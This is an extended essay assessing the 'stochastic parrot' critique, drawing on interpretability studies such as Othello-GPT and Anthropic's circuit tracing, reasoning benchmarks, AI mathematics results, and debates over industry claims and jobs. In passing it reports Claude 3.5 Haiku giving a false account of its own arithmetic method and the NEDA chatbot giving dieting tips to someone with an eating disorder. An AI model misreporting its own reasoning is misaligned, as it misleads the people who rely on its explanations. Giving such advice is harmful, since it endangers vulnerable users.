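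The coconut catapult is another case. In *polly wants a better argument*, segyges points out that some models trained only on text can give instructions for building a catapult, and that researchers have benchmarks for household know-how, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. This is weaker evidence than the sums, because the bottle trick is widely available online and a model could reproduce it.

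### A board that nobody showed the model

The board game Othello allows a cleaner test of what a text predictor can learn. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell from a list of past moves which moves are legal now, one has to work out which discs have flipped, some of them many times.

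Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of moves from games that a program had played at random. The model received only the names of the squares played, in order, without the board or the rules, and was trained to predict the next one. After training, about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was an illegal move. To check that it wasn't recalling memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible. That copy did almost as well when tested on the excluded games.

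Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board inside Othello-GPT. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a network at a given moment. They trained one probe for each square to predict whether that square was black, white or empty partway through a game. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about a quarter of the time, so the probes weren't working out the position by themselves.

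A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so the researchers also altered the model's internal numbers until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the model complete its prediction. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, against 2.7 for an unaltered model. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which the training data can't have contained. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes these interventions as confirmation that the internal board causes the model's choices.

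*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the result with a story. A bird listens to people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out moves itself, nearly all of them legal. The players then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. This makes it hard to maintain that the bird is only repeating sounds.

Follow-up work strengthened the finding. Li's simple linear probes had given poor results, and the more complicated ones left some suspicion that they were working out part of the board state themselves rather than reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the poor results in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so its encoding of a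 black disc reverses at every move. Linear probes worked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and the researchers could change the model's moves by adding a single list of numbers to its internal state.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) dropped the labelled probes and tested several larger models trained on Othello moves. The researchers used a method developed for matching the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. They tried to match each model's internal vectors for the squares to a real board, without information on which vector belonged to which square. In some cases the match was up to 99 percent correct.

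For Othello-GPT, this refutes one reading of the 2021 paper's claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world", namely that the network contains no structure matching how things are. The probes don't refute another reading, that nothing ties such a structure to actual boards. But the 99 percent match makes that reading less important, since the relations among the squares were nearly enough to identify each one. Othello is also an easy case for this kind of learning because the game has a small set of exact rules. The program that wrote the data followed them perfectly, while people writing about Texas or carrots are less accurate.

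### Inside a commercial model

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar with the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute network that breaks the model's activity into many features, some of which respond to recognisable things such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They then traced which features feed into which others, and checked the result by turning features up or down in the real model.

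In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing showed two routes to the answer, "Austin". One was a direct link, of the kind that could form because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often appear in the same texts. In the other, "Dallas" activated Texas features, which combined with the features for a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

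Another prompt asked for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Anthropic calls this planning, a word the critics would avoid, but the finding doesn't depend on the word. The model produces one token at a time, but its calculation at one token can already involve a word due several tokens later, so "stitching by local likelihood" describes the process poorly.

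The same study examined how the model added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had calculated the sum but gave a false account of its method, which supports the critics' warning against treating a chatbot's remarks about itself as reliable evidence.

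These findings come from a company examining its own product. The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of the computation. The study therefore establishes that intermediate steps exist in some cases, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's output comes from them.

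### Good predictions from a bad map

Some researchers infer a general law from results like these. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", as quoted in *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of the 2021 paper). If prediction always forced a network to learn how the world works, any network that predicted text well would have a good internal model of the world.

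For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models became extremely good at choosing legal turns and reaching the destination. The researchers then reconstructed the street maps implied by the models' outputs. Some of the maps had streets with impossible directions and roads passing over other roads. When the researchers closed one percent of the streets and forced detours, Vafa reported, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

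Their measures test whether a model tracks its current state. Two routes that end at the same corner should leave the same set of possible continuations, and routes that end at different corners should leave different sets. A model can predict the next turn well and still do badly on both measures. Models trained on random journeys or random Othello games did much better than those trained on sensible ones, probably because people who play or drive well visit fewer of the possible states.

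In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits until it could predict where planets would go, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they recovered was nonsense, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different nonsense formula. The paper also found that models trained to reconstruct an Othello board often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged.

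The orbit result counts against Sutskever's law, but it doesn't show that language models are only parrots. Astronomers before Kepler also predicted the planets' positions well, using circles upon circles, and that was more than parroting. Training a model to predict favors whatever internal structure improves its next guess. In Othello, that structure captured close to the whole board. For the orbits, it gave the right positions without capturing the force behind them. Together, the experiments contradict both the claim that text predictors never model the world and the claim that they must. Finding out what a particular model has learned about a particular subject therefore requires examining that model.

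### Extra kiwis and the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers also test models by changing a problem slightly and seeing how the answer changes. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. All the models tested did substantially worse with such additions. A program that had only learned that "but" followed by a number usually calls for subtraction would make this mistake.

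In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published the better-known Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which companies train to write out long stretches of working before answering. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. The models did well with small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero once the stacks reached a certain size. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

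Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude listed as a co-author. It argued that the models were running out of room to write down thousands of moves, and that they succeeded with 15 discs when asked for a short program to print the moves. It also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about the impossible puzzles was correct.

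Part of Apple's result still holds after the reply. One model could give about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about five in a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in only eleven, so neither length nor impossibility explains the failure. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in textbooks and on web pages, while the river puzzle in that form is rarer. The parrot critique would predict this kind of failure.

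The critics are right that such a failure is evidence about how these systems work. But the evidence concerns models from early 2025, and failure on one puzzle doesn't establish a limit for later models or cancel out success on other problems. Anyone who claims that models only recombine familiar strings has to explain the problems they solve as well as those they fail.

### The mathematics of 2026

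The successes in mathematics are now very hard to explain that way. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In December 2026 "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a post by djbinder on the online forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

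Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had reached in the previous decade. These figures don't support the deflating explanation of the AI results, that computers are good at searching for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight.

Such results are a poor fit for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of observed text. Nobody had ever observed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and one false step can invalidate a whole proof. A system that got each step right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, would produce a sound 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004).

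When a system makes many attempts and discards the failures, the checking supplies some of its reliability, so the whole system and the people who run it deserve credit, as well as the language model. But checking works only if the model's proposals are already very good. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a filter would never find a proof among them if the proposals were haphazard. Whatever makes the proposals good must track something about the mathematics.

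Critics reply that mathematics may be the one subject where form is enough. Whether a formal proof is valid depends only on whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules for rearranging symbols. Proof checkers such as Lean, a program that many mathematicians use, can therefore verify proofs without understanding what a number is. The work of Merrill and colleagues is consistent with this, since arithmetic was their favourable case. On this view, a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still understand a message about a bear no better than the octopus does in the thought experiment.

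I think this reply is partly right, since great mathematics doesn't show that a system understands people. But it has two problems. In 2020, Bender and Koller gave arithmetic as an example of a world outside language that a text predictor couldn't reach, so a critic who now places mathematics inside language has given up that example. Finding a proof is also different from checking one. The rules allow endless correct steps from any starting point, nearly all of them useless, and don't determine which to take. People choose with the help of ideas about what the symbols mean. If a system can choose as well or better without such ideas, then meaning in the critics' sense is unnecessary for some of the hardest intellectual work.

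### Seven claims under one name

People who say "stochastic parrot" can therefore mean quite different things, and the evidence bears on each meaning differently. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 LessWrong post, separates seven claims and gives a verdict on each. The last column of the table below compares each claim with the evidence.

| Name in the post | Claim | Post's verdict | On the evidence |
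|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | A model is a record of which tokens follow which | Dead | Refuted |
| Optimisation-artifact | Its competence is brittle pattern-matching that fails on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead | Refuted as a general rule; open for particular tasks |
| Unreasoning | It has the wrong kind of internal process to count as reasoning | Ill or dead | Open if the critic specifies the process |
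| Frozen | It can't revise its beliefs | Dead | Refuted for behaviour |
| Teleological | It has no real goals | Ill | Open for behaviour; otherwise a matter of definition |
| Social normative | It can't answer for what it says | Caged and unkillable | Not a claim that tests of the model can settle |
| Spiritual | It lacks some non-physical or non-computational ingredient | Unkillable | Not empirical |

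The first claim takes its name from Markov chains, processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. Strictly speaking, a language model that reads a limited stretch of text is a Markov chain whose state is that whole stretch. But the evidence refutes the idea that the model is a stored table of frequencies. Nearly every long text is new, so a table would have no entry for it. Gilestro adds in *The Mimicry Trap* that models are far smaller than their training data and so can't be lookup tables. The 2021 paper didn't make this mistake, since it distinguished newer models from older ones that counted short sequences.

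The claim that language models are frozen rests on the fact that a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. But if a user writes that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, later answers in that conversation use Thursday. Anyone who refuses to call this belief revision because no parameter changed is arguing about a word. The claim that models do not reason is harder to settle. The psychologist Gary Marcus, the post's main example, holds that reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules. Researchers can test this view by looking for structures that function as variables and rules, and Marcus accepts that evidence could overturn it.

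The list lacks a separate entry for the link between words and things outside language, which was Bender and Koller's main concern and which the Othello work leaves partly open. The post also argues that the slogan holds together a "conflationary alliance", a group whose members appear to agree because they use one phrase for different beliefs. Critics whose version has failed can then switch to another without saying so. This is a fair description of how people use the phrase, but it fits Bender poorly, because she has defended much the same argument about form since 2020.

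Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on the 2021 paper no longer agree about how widely its critique applies. Mitchell's 2026 blog post, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, distinguishes a language model from the larger AI systems that companies build around one. She writes that the phrase applies only to the language model and was meant to expose the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluency.

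### Whether any performance could count

Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks the parrot critique follows the same reasoning as much older refusals to recognize intelligence. His main example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished poetry in 1773. Boston printers had refused the poems because they didn't believe an African woman could have written them, and eighteen prominent men examined Wheatley and signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the work as imitation. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap, in which the critic defines real intelligence so that certain candidates can't qualify, then treats everything they do as a copy of it.

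The comparison is uncomfortable, and Gilestro insists that the moral situations have nothing in common and that only the form of the argument recurs. In slides from a February 2026 lecture, Bender objected to a similar comparison by Agüera y Arcas, who had likened language models to Deafblind people to show that concepts don't depend on any one sense. Bender replied that this dehumanises Deafblind people by likening them to something that isn't human. Her objection is a reason to choose examples carefully, but it doesn't affect Gilestro's logical point, which would be the same if the example were an octopus.

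Gilestro is right that a view no performance could count against isn't a finding about performance. But Gilestro is too quick to compare the suspicion that a model has memorised test questions with the suspicion that Wheatley had merely absorbed her owners' library. Nobody discounts an expert's knowledge because it came from books, as Gilestro says, but examiners do discount a candidate who has seen the exam paper. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training stopped, and much worse on later ones. The suspicion of copying was a hypothesis there, and the test bore it out. No performance could count against that suspicion only if the critic keeps it after the model has solved the new problems too.

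Bender has sometimes spoken as if evidence could matter. In a 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender called it an extraordinary claim that language models understand, and asked for extraordinary evidence. Someone could meet that standard, but under the "a priori" argument of 2020, nobody could meet it for a text-only model, however good its answers were. The two positions conflict unless Bender says what evidence would be enough.

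In *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (2026), Ishani Ray and Olivia Guest reject both using the parrot metaphor to dismiss language models and softening the critique each time the models improve. They ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", which they consider a better question than whether the models work. They want the metaphor to specify what people lose when they hand over thinking to these systems, and whose labour the systems displace.

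This weakens the mathematical results as an objection, because somebody can accept every proof and still ask what happens to students who never learn to construct one. That is a good question, and no benchmark measures the effect on those students. But Ray and Guest also contrast statistical pattern-matching with the "iterative, grounded processes that constitute thinking", which is partly a factual claim about how models work. Software that runs a program, reads the error and tries again is iterative in the ordinary sense, and the experiments tracing Texas and "rabbit" were attempts to find out how the model was working. Ray and Guest's position therefore depends on experiments that it seems to bypass.

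Bender's position has changed little. In a June 2026 interview with Gwendolyn Rak for IEEE Spectrum, "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'", Bender said that the phrase was never intended as an insult, though others use it as one. Bender said it was meant, like the octopus, to give people who don't build these systems a vivid picture of what they do. In the February 2026 slides, Bender still says that the "only input is form" for language models and that the octopus learns only patterns in form. That is accurate for GPT-3, which the slides name, but out of date for models whose training includes images and the results of running code.

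The same slides suggest that buyers of any system sold as AI should ask whether its input contains enough information to produce an accurate output. This question is a better test than the metaphor because the answer varies with the task. A list of Othello moves contains enough information to reconstruct the board, but a photograph of a face doesn't contain enough to tell whether the person is a criminal, a use of AI that Bender attacks in the lecture.

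## The charge against the industry's promises, and whether those promises need a machine that understands

Bender wants buyers to ask whether a system's input contains enough information for an accurate output. That question is useful only if the buyer knows what the system is and what it is supposed to do, and the critics complain that the industry's vocabulary hides both.

### One name for many machines

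In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the name to a grant proposal by the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. They proposed to work on programming languages, neural networks, machines that improve themselves and several other problems. In Bender's account, "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy needed a name that would cover all these topics, appeal to a funder and keep the group separate from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics.

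People have used the term "artificial intelligence" for programs as different as those that play chess, match faces and predict the shapes of proteins. Bender argues that the shared name leads people to extend their trust in one product to another. She says it also creates the illusion of a single system that does all these things and so seems able to learn flexibly, when "these are all separate systems", each built for its own purpose.

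The point about separate systems holds for protein prediction and face matching, but less well for language models, since the same model can now translate a letter, write a program and answer a question about tax law. Bender distinguishes a learning method that works on many kinds of data from a machine that learns as flexibly as people do. A language model of this kind falls somewhere between the two.

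The complaint about lumping also applies to *The AI Con*. LLRX's *Book Review* (2025), by a lawyer who writes about legal technology, objects that Bender and Hanna themselves mix older predictive software, such as credit scoring, with chatbots, although the two have different faults. One of the book's examples is nH Predict, an algorithm that the insurer UnitedHealth used to decide how long to pay for patients' nursing care. Bender and Hanna report that a 2023 lawsuit alleged the company knew the algorithm had a 90 percent error rate. If true, this is a scandal, but it has nothing to do with whether text predictors understand language.

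### A goal that nobody has pinned down

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the industry's name for a machine that can do more or less everything people can. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) collects attempts to define it. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

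Hanna and Bender think the word's real use is to inspire awe, which makes a program that predicts words seem suited to very different work. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who suggested that AI could solve traffic problems and homelessness, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said not to worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. In *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with her and Hanna, Bender calls such hopes "magical thinking" because the obstacles to climate action are political and more calculation won't remove them.

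Margaret Mitchell, Salvaggio and fourteen co-authors object to AGI as a scientific goal. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they argue that emphasizing AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify what they work on and has brought the field controversy instead of shared aims.

The vagueness of "AGI" matters most when money or law depends on reaching it. According to Bender and Hanna, OpenAI has said that its own board will decide when the company has achieved AGI, so the company judges its own success. But a vague word can still apply to something real. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile blog review, points out that people know things even though philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge.

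The definitions also differ in how vague they are. OpenAI's leaves open whether "outperform" means better or merely cheaper, and whether unpaid care counts as valuable, but someone could still check it against a list of occupations. The profit test is exact, but it measures a business's earnings, so a company could pass it by selling advertisements in a mediocre chatbot with enough users.

### The exam and the doctor

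The critics' most practical charge is that companies sell fluent text as if it were a professional service. *The AI Con* covers this in the chapter "If It Quacks Like a Doc". In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of the book, Bender and Hanna explain that because people use language in almost every activity, a machine that mimics language seems close to providing diagnoses, tutoring and legal representation for the price of electricity. They write that what matters in these services is the thought behind the words and the relationships the words help to build.

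One of their cases is Med-PaLM, a language model that Google adapted for medical questions. In late 2022, according to Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor*, researchers at Google and its sister company DeepMind reported that it scored 67.6 percent on a benchmark of US medical licensing exam questions. Google later advertised it as the first AI system to exceed the pass mark on questions of that style.

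In *Med-PaLM or Facepalm?*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) discussed Google's announcement with Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist. Bender noted that the model had answered exam-style questions but had never taken the exam itself. Google had looked for test questions in the training data by searching for identical runs of 25 words, so a question with one synonym swapped in could have gone undetected. Daneshjou added that the exam is a poor guide even to human doctors, since studies have found that scores don't track clinical skill. In an exam question, the symptoms, the examination and the laboratory results all point to one diagnosis. That is rarely true of real patients, and a doctor has to gather information over time.

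These objections would apply equally to a machine that understood every word, because none of them depends on what goes on inside a language model.

Bender made a different kind of objection to Google's remark that answering such a question requires the reader to understand symptoms and perform complex reasoning. She said that may be true of human candidates, but a language model only has to extrude text that matches one of the options. This is the parrot argument, and it is the weakest of the objections because it doesn't explain the model's score. A listener joked that a fishbowl filled with pieces of the answer key would be qualified to practise medicine too. With four options per question, drawing answers from the fishbowl would be right about a quarter of the time.

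Google also had doctors compare the model's longer answers with answers written by physicians. By Hanna's reading, the two were about equal on most measures of quality. The model's answers contained more wrong or irrelevant information, and the physicians' answers left more out. Hanna doubted that a small panel could rate something like "possible harm" with any precision.

Bender and Hanna also mention that Greg Corrado, Google's head of health AI, said he wouldn't want Med-PaLM to be part of his family's health care. Slashdot quotes him as saying that the technology was not "yet at a place" where he would want it there. That was a damaging admission about 2023, but Bender and Hanna leave out the "yet" and make it sound permanent.

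A worse case from the book is that of NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity that replaced the people on its helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. According to Bender and Hanna, the chatbot's replies to the activist Sharon Maxwell included tips on counting calories and losing one or two pounds a week. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it is dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder. The parrot argument does explain a failure like this, because the words were typical of the topic but wrong for the person who had asked. NEDA withdrew the chatbot and then closed the helpline.

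The evidence is better for medical imaging. The cardiologist Eric Topol writes, in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), that AI's most significant contribution so far is more accurate reading of medical images, and that randomised trials have confirmed it. Bender and Hanna also make an exception for radiology. Unlike Med-PaLM's exam score, a randomised trial can show whether a tool helps, because it compares what happens with and without the tool. It can do this without settling whether the tool understands anything.

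Their position on text is now absolute. In November 2025 their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, said that nobody should use any chatbot for medical or legal advice. This is a reasonable warning about untested products, but a permanent rule would have to hold even if a trial found that patients did better with a chatbot than without one.

### Bender against Bubeck

Bender debated Bubeck on 25 March 2025 at the Computer History Museum in California, in the critics' best-known public argument with a booster. Bubeck had led the Microsoft team behind *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which reported that the language model GPT-4 could solve new and difficult tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and called this the first "sparks" of AGI.

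Bender and Hanna had already attacked the paper. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an excerpt from their book, they describe how an early version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups largely to genes. When they pointed this out, Bubeck's team removed the citation and the definition. Bender and Hanna argue that the idea of general intelligence is racist at its root. That history is a good reason not to rank people by a single number, but it isn't evidence of whether GPT-4 solved the problems.

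The Computer History Museum asked whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data. According to the museum, Bender repeated in her opening statement the argument that the models work only with the form of language and users supply the meaning. Sensible answers therefore prove little, since they test only how closely the system models its training data. Bender said that companies must not hide the data that would let others check.

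Bubeck said that within a couple of years, models had gone from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. He didn't offer this as proof of understanding, which he called "in the eye of the beholder". In his view, benchmarks measure progress, but one can judge a system's understanding only by talking to it and probing the depth of that understanding. He also suggested that people ask whether the chatbot had helped them understand something.

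Bender argued from what goes into a model and Bubeck from what comes out. Bender had asked for extraordinary evidence, but neither debater proposed a test that the other had agreed in advance to accept. Bubeck ended by calling understanding a continuum and saying the models were both parrot and spark.

They came closest to a usable disagreement over ARC, a set of puzzles designed to measure general reasoning. Bender observed that any benchmark is a selection, with a "whole wide world" outside it. Scores on ARC's second version have since risen sharply. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent, according to figures from ARC Prize, the benchmark's organisers, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Bender's observation applies equally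 to the new score, so evidence for or against it has to come from outside benchmarks.

By their closing remarks, Bender and Bubeck were both talking about the results of using the tools. Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts, where it is "worse than nothing". Bubeck advised them to try the tools and see whether they found them valuable.

### Promises about minds and promises about output

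The table divides several of the industry claims that the critics attack into those about what a system is and those only about what it will do.

| Claim | Does it assert a mind? | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, then at OpenAI, 2022: large neural networks may be "slightly conscious" | Yes | The networks have no experience |
| Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, 2022: the language model LaMDA is sentient | Yes | LaMDA feels nothing |
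| Agüera y Arcas, 2022: LaMDA does "understand" concepts | Yes | It never gets from words to what people mean |
| Google, 2023: Med-PaLM gives high-quality medical answers | No | The answers are often wrong or harmful |
| OpenAI's charter: AGI will outperform people at most economically valuable work | No | People go on doing most of that work better |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: a system will generate $100 billion in profit | No | It earns less |

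If the parrot argument is sound, it directly refutes Agüera y Arcas's claim. The critics would extend it to the claims about consciousness and feeling, though neither is part of the argument about form. Bender and Hanna say that claims of consciousness are "a tactic to sell you on AI". Lemoine is a poor example of this tactic, since Google denied his claim and fired him for leaking confidential information.

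Other claims mix language about minds with promises about results. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined "a country of geniuses in a data center". "Sparks of artificial general intelligence" is similar, because all the evidence in the paper was about performance.

For promises about output, the critics need another premise:

1. Language models don't understand.
2. Only something that understands can do this work well.
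3. So language models can't do this work well.

The second line, that the task requires understanding, is a factual claim about each kind of work. Bender and Hanna's own example of the calculator shows that it is false for arithmetic, and Bender and Koller accepted that accurate translation might not need understanding either. But a critic who concedes that a job doesn't need understanding also gives up this objection to the industry's promise about that job.

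LLRX's reviewer says the underlying mistake is confusing process with outcome. He cites an interview in which the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz told Bender and Hanna that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short stay in Paris. They advised him to forget about efficiency, look at French newspapers and ask people in the city for tips, but Kantrowitz doesn't speak French. A visitor with two free afternoons mostly needs a good list of places, and how it was made matters less.

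For some services, though, the process is part of what people need. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would join the cabinet and decide on public contracts, to prevent corruption. In her 2026 article, Bender argues that if the decisions follow mechanically from rules, ordinary software could make them, and if they need judgment, the officials elected to exercise it are avoiding their duty. Even if Diella picked the same contractors as an honest minister, losing bidders would have nobody to question and voters would have nobody to remove. This argument doesn't need the premise that models can't understand, and it would still hold however much the model improved, but it applies much better to judges and ministers than to programmers.

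### Paid work in late 2026

Whether a lack of understanding limits ordinary paid work is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed since the book came out. Bender and Hanna's slogan is that AI won't take your job but will make it a lot worse. In the May 2025 interview with Hendrix, Hanna supported it with the example of a Microsoft software project in which Copilot, the company's coding assistant, had proposed a fix. As she recalled, though she warned she might not be exact, Copilot added a check for an error without fixing the cause, and the programmer in charge had to work to get it to write tests. She also cited a Danish survey of about 25,000 workers, which she summarised as finding no real gain in productivity, or gains that came with new tasks.

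The evaluation organisation METR measures something closer to what such a programmer needs to know. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with answers that a computer or a person can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

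For writing software, which is economically valuable work, the premise that only something with understanding can do the work well looks false, unless the critics accept that the models understand. But a model that succeeds half the time still leaves plenty for people to do. Suppose a task would take a programmer 27 hours, and checking the model's attempt takes 3. If the attempt fails half the time and the programmer then starts afresh, the task takes 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 hours on average, which saves 10.5 hours. If checking takes more than 13.5 hours, using the model takes longer on average than working without it. Hanna's complaint that workers end up babysitting chatbots can therefore be true of tasks that are slow to check, even when the model is very capable. Programmers who now mostly check programs instead of writing them may also find the job worse, however much time the firm saves.

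For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on less tidy tasks, taken from its own staff's work, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

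This is good evidence for Bender's point about benchmarks, since two models with nearly equal scores did noticeably different work. It also supports Daneshjou's contrast between an exam question and a patient. Reusing old ideas and missing the main finding are roughly what one would expect from a stochastic parrot.

The parrot argument still explains these results badly. Both models learned from text and, on the critics' view, neither understands anything, so a lack of understanding can't be why one scored 65 and the other 82. Nor can it explain why the time horizon rose from one hour to 27 in twenty months. Something that differs between models and grows with time must explain much of these results. A critic could say that models approximate understanding more and more closely, but that view is similar to Bubeck's continuum, and it sets no limit on how good the approximation can get.

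Evidence from the economy as a whole is less favourable to the boosters. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent together with the accompanying boom in share prices. The first figure is small for such a large investment because most of the money goes on imports. When an American company buys a chip from abroad, investment rises, but statisticians subtract the import, so the purchase adds almost nothing to American output.

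Neither figure measures what AI does once the data centres are built, since construction would add to output even if they all stood idle. The promises depend on productivity, or output per hour of work, and there Furman found the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". Anyone who promised that AI would already have transformed the economy was wrong. But the estimate doesn't show why the gain is small. Models may fail at most real jobs, as Epoch's results suggest, or firms may need years to reorganise around tools that could handle only hour-long tasks in early 2025. If the parrot argument is right, the gain will stay small, and an estimate made in a few years will be better evidence about that than anything available now.

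### The reviewers, and what Bender has said in reply

The most serious criticism of *The AI Con* is *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (Raju 2025), by a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru who shares much of the book's politics. He agrees that biased software for bail and child welfare decisions is a con, that companies hide the labour of the people who clean up their products, and that they profit from work that volunteers shared freely. He thinks the book gives the last point too little space.

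He objects that the science can be real even if the industry is greedy. He finds it inexplicable that a book that discusses AI in science omits the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, part of which went to researchers who had used AI to predict how proteins fold. He grants that one might have expected a program trained to guess the next token to produce plausible nonsense, but he calls language models' much better performance one of the most startling discoveries of recent years.

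Raju then argues that underrating the technology also means underrating its dangers. When the textile mills of Mumbai and Ahmedabad closed about forty years ago, fairly privileged workers suddenly became poor, and sectarian politics grew. He fears something similar for the programmers of Bengaluru, and worries that AI will help the United States regain its dominance over other countries. Someone who believes that AI won't replace jobs has little reason to prepare for either. METR's results make this objection stronger now than when Raju wrote, though Furman's suggest that any such shock has hardly begun to show in American productivity.

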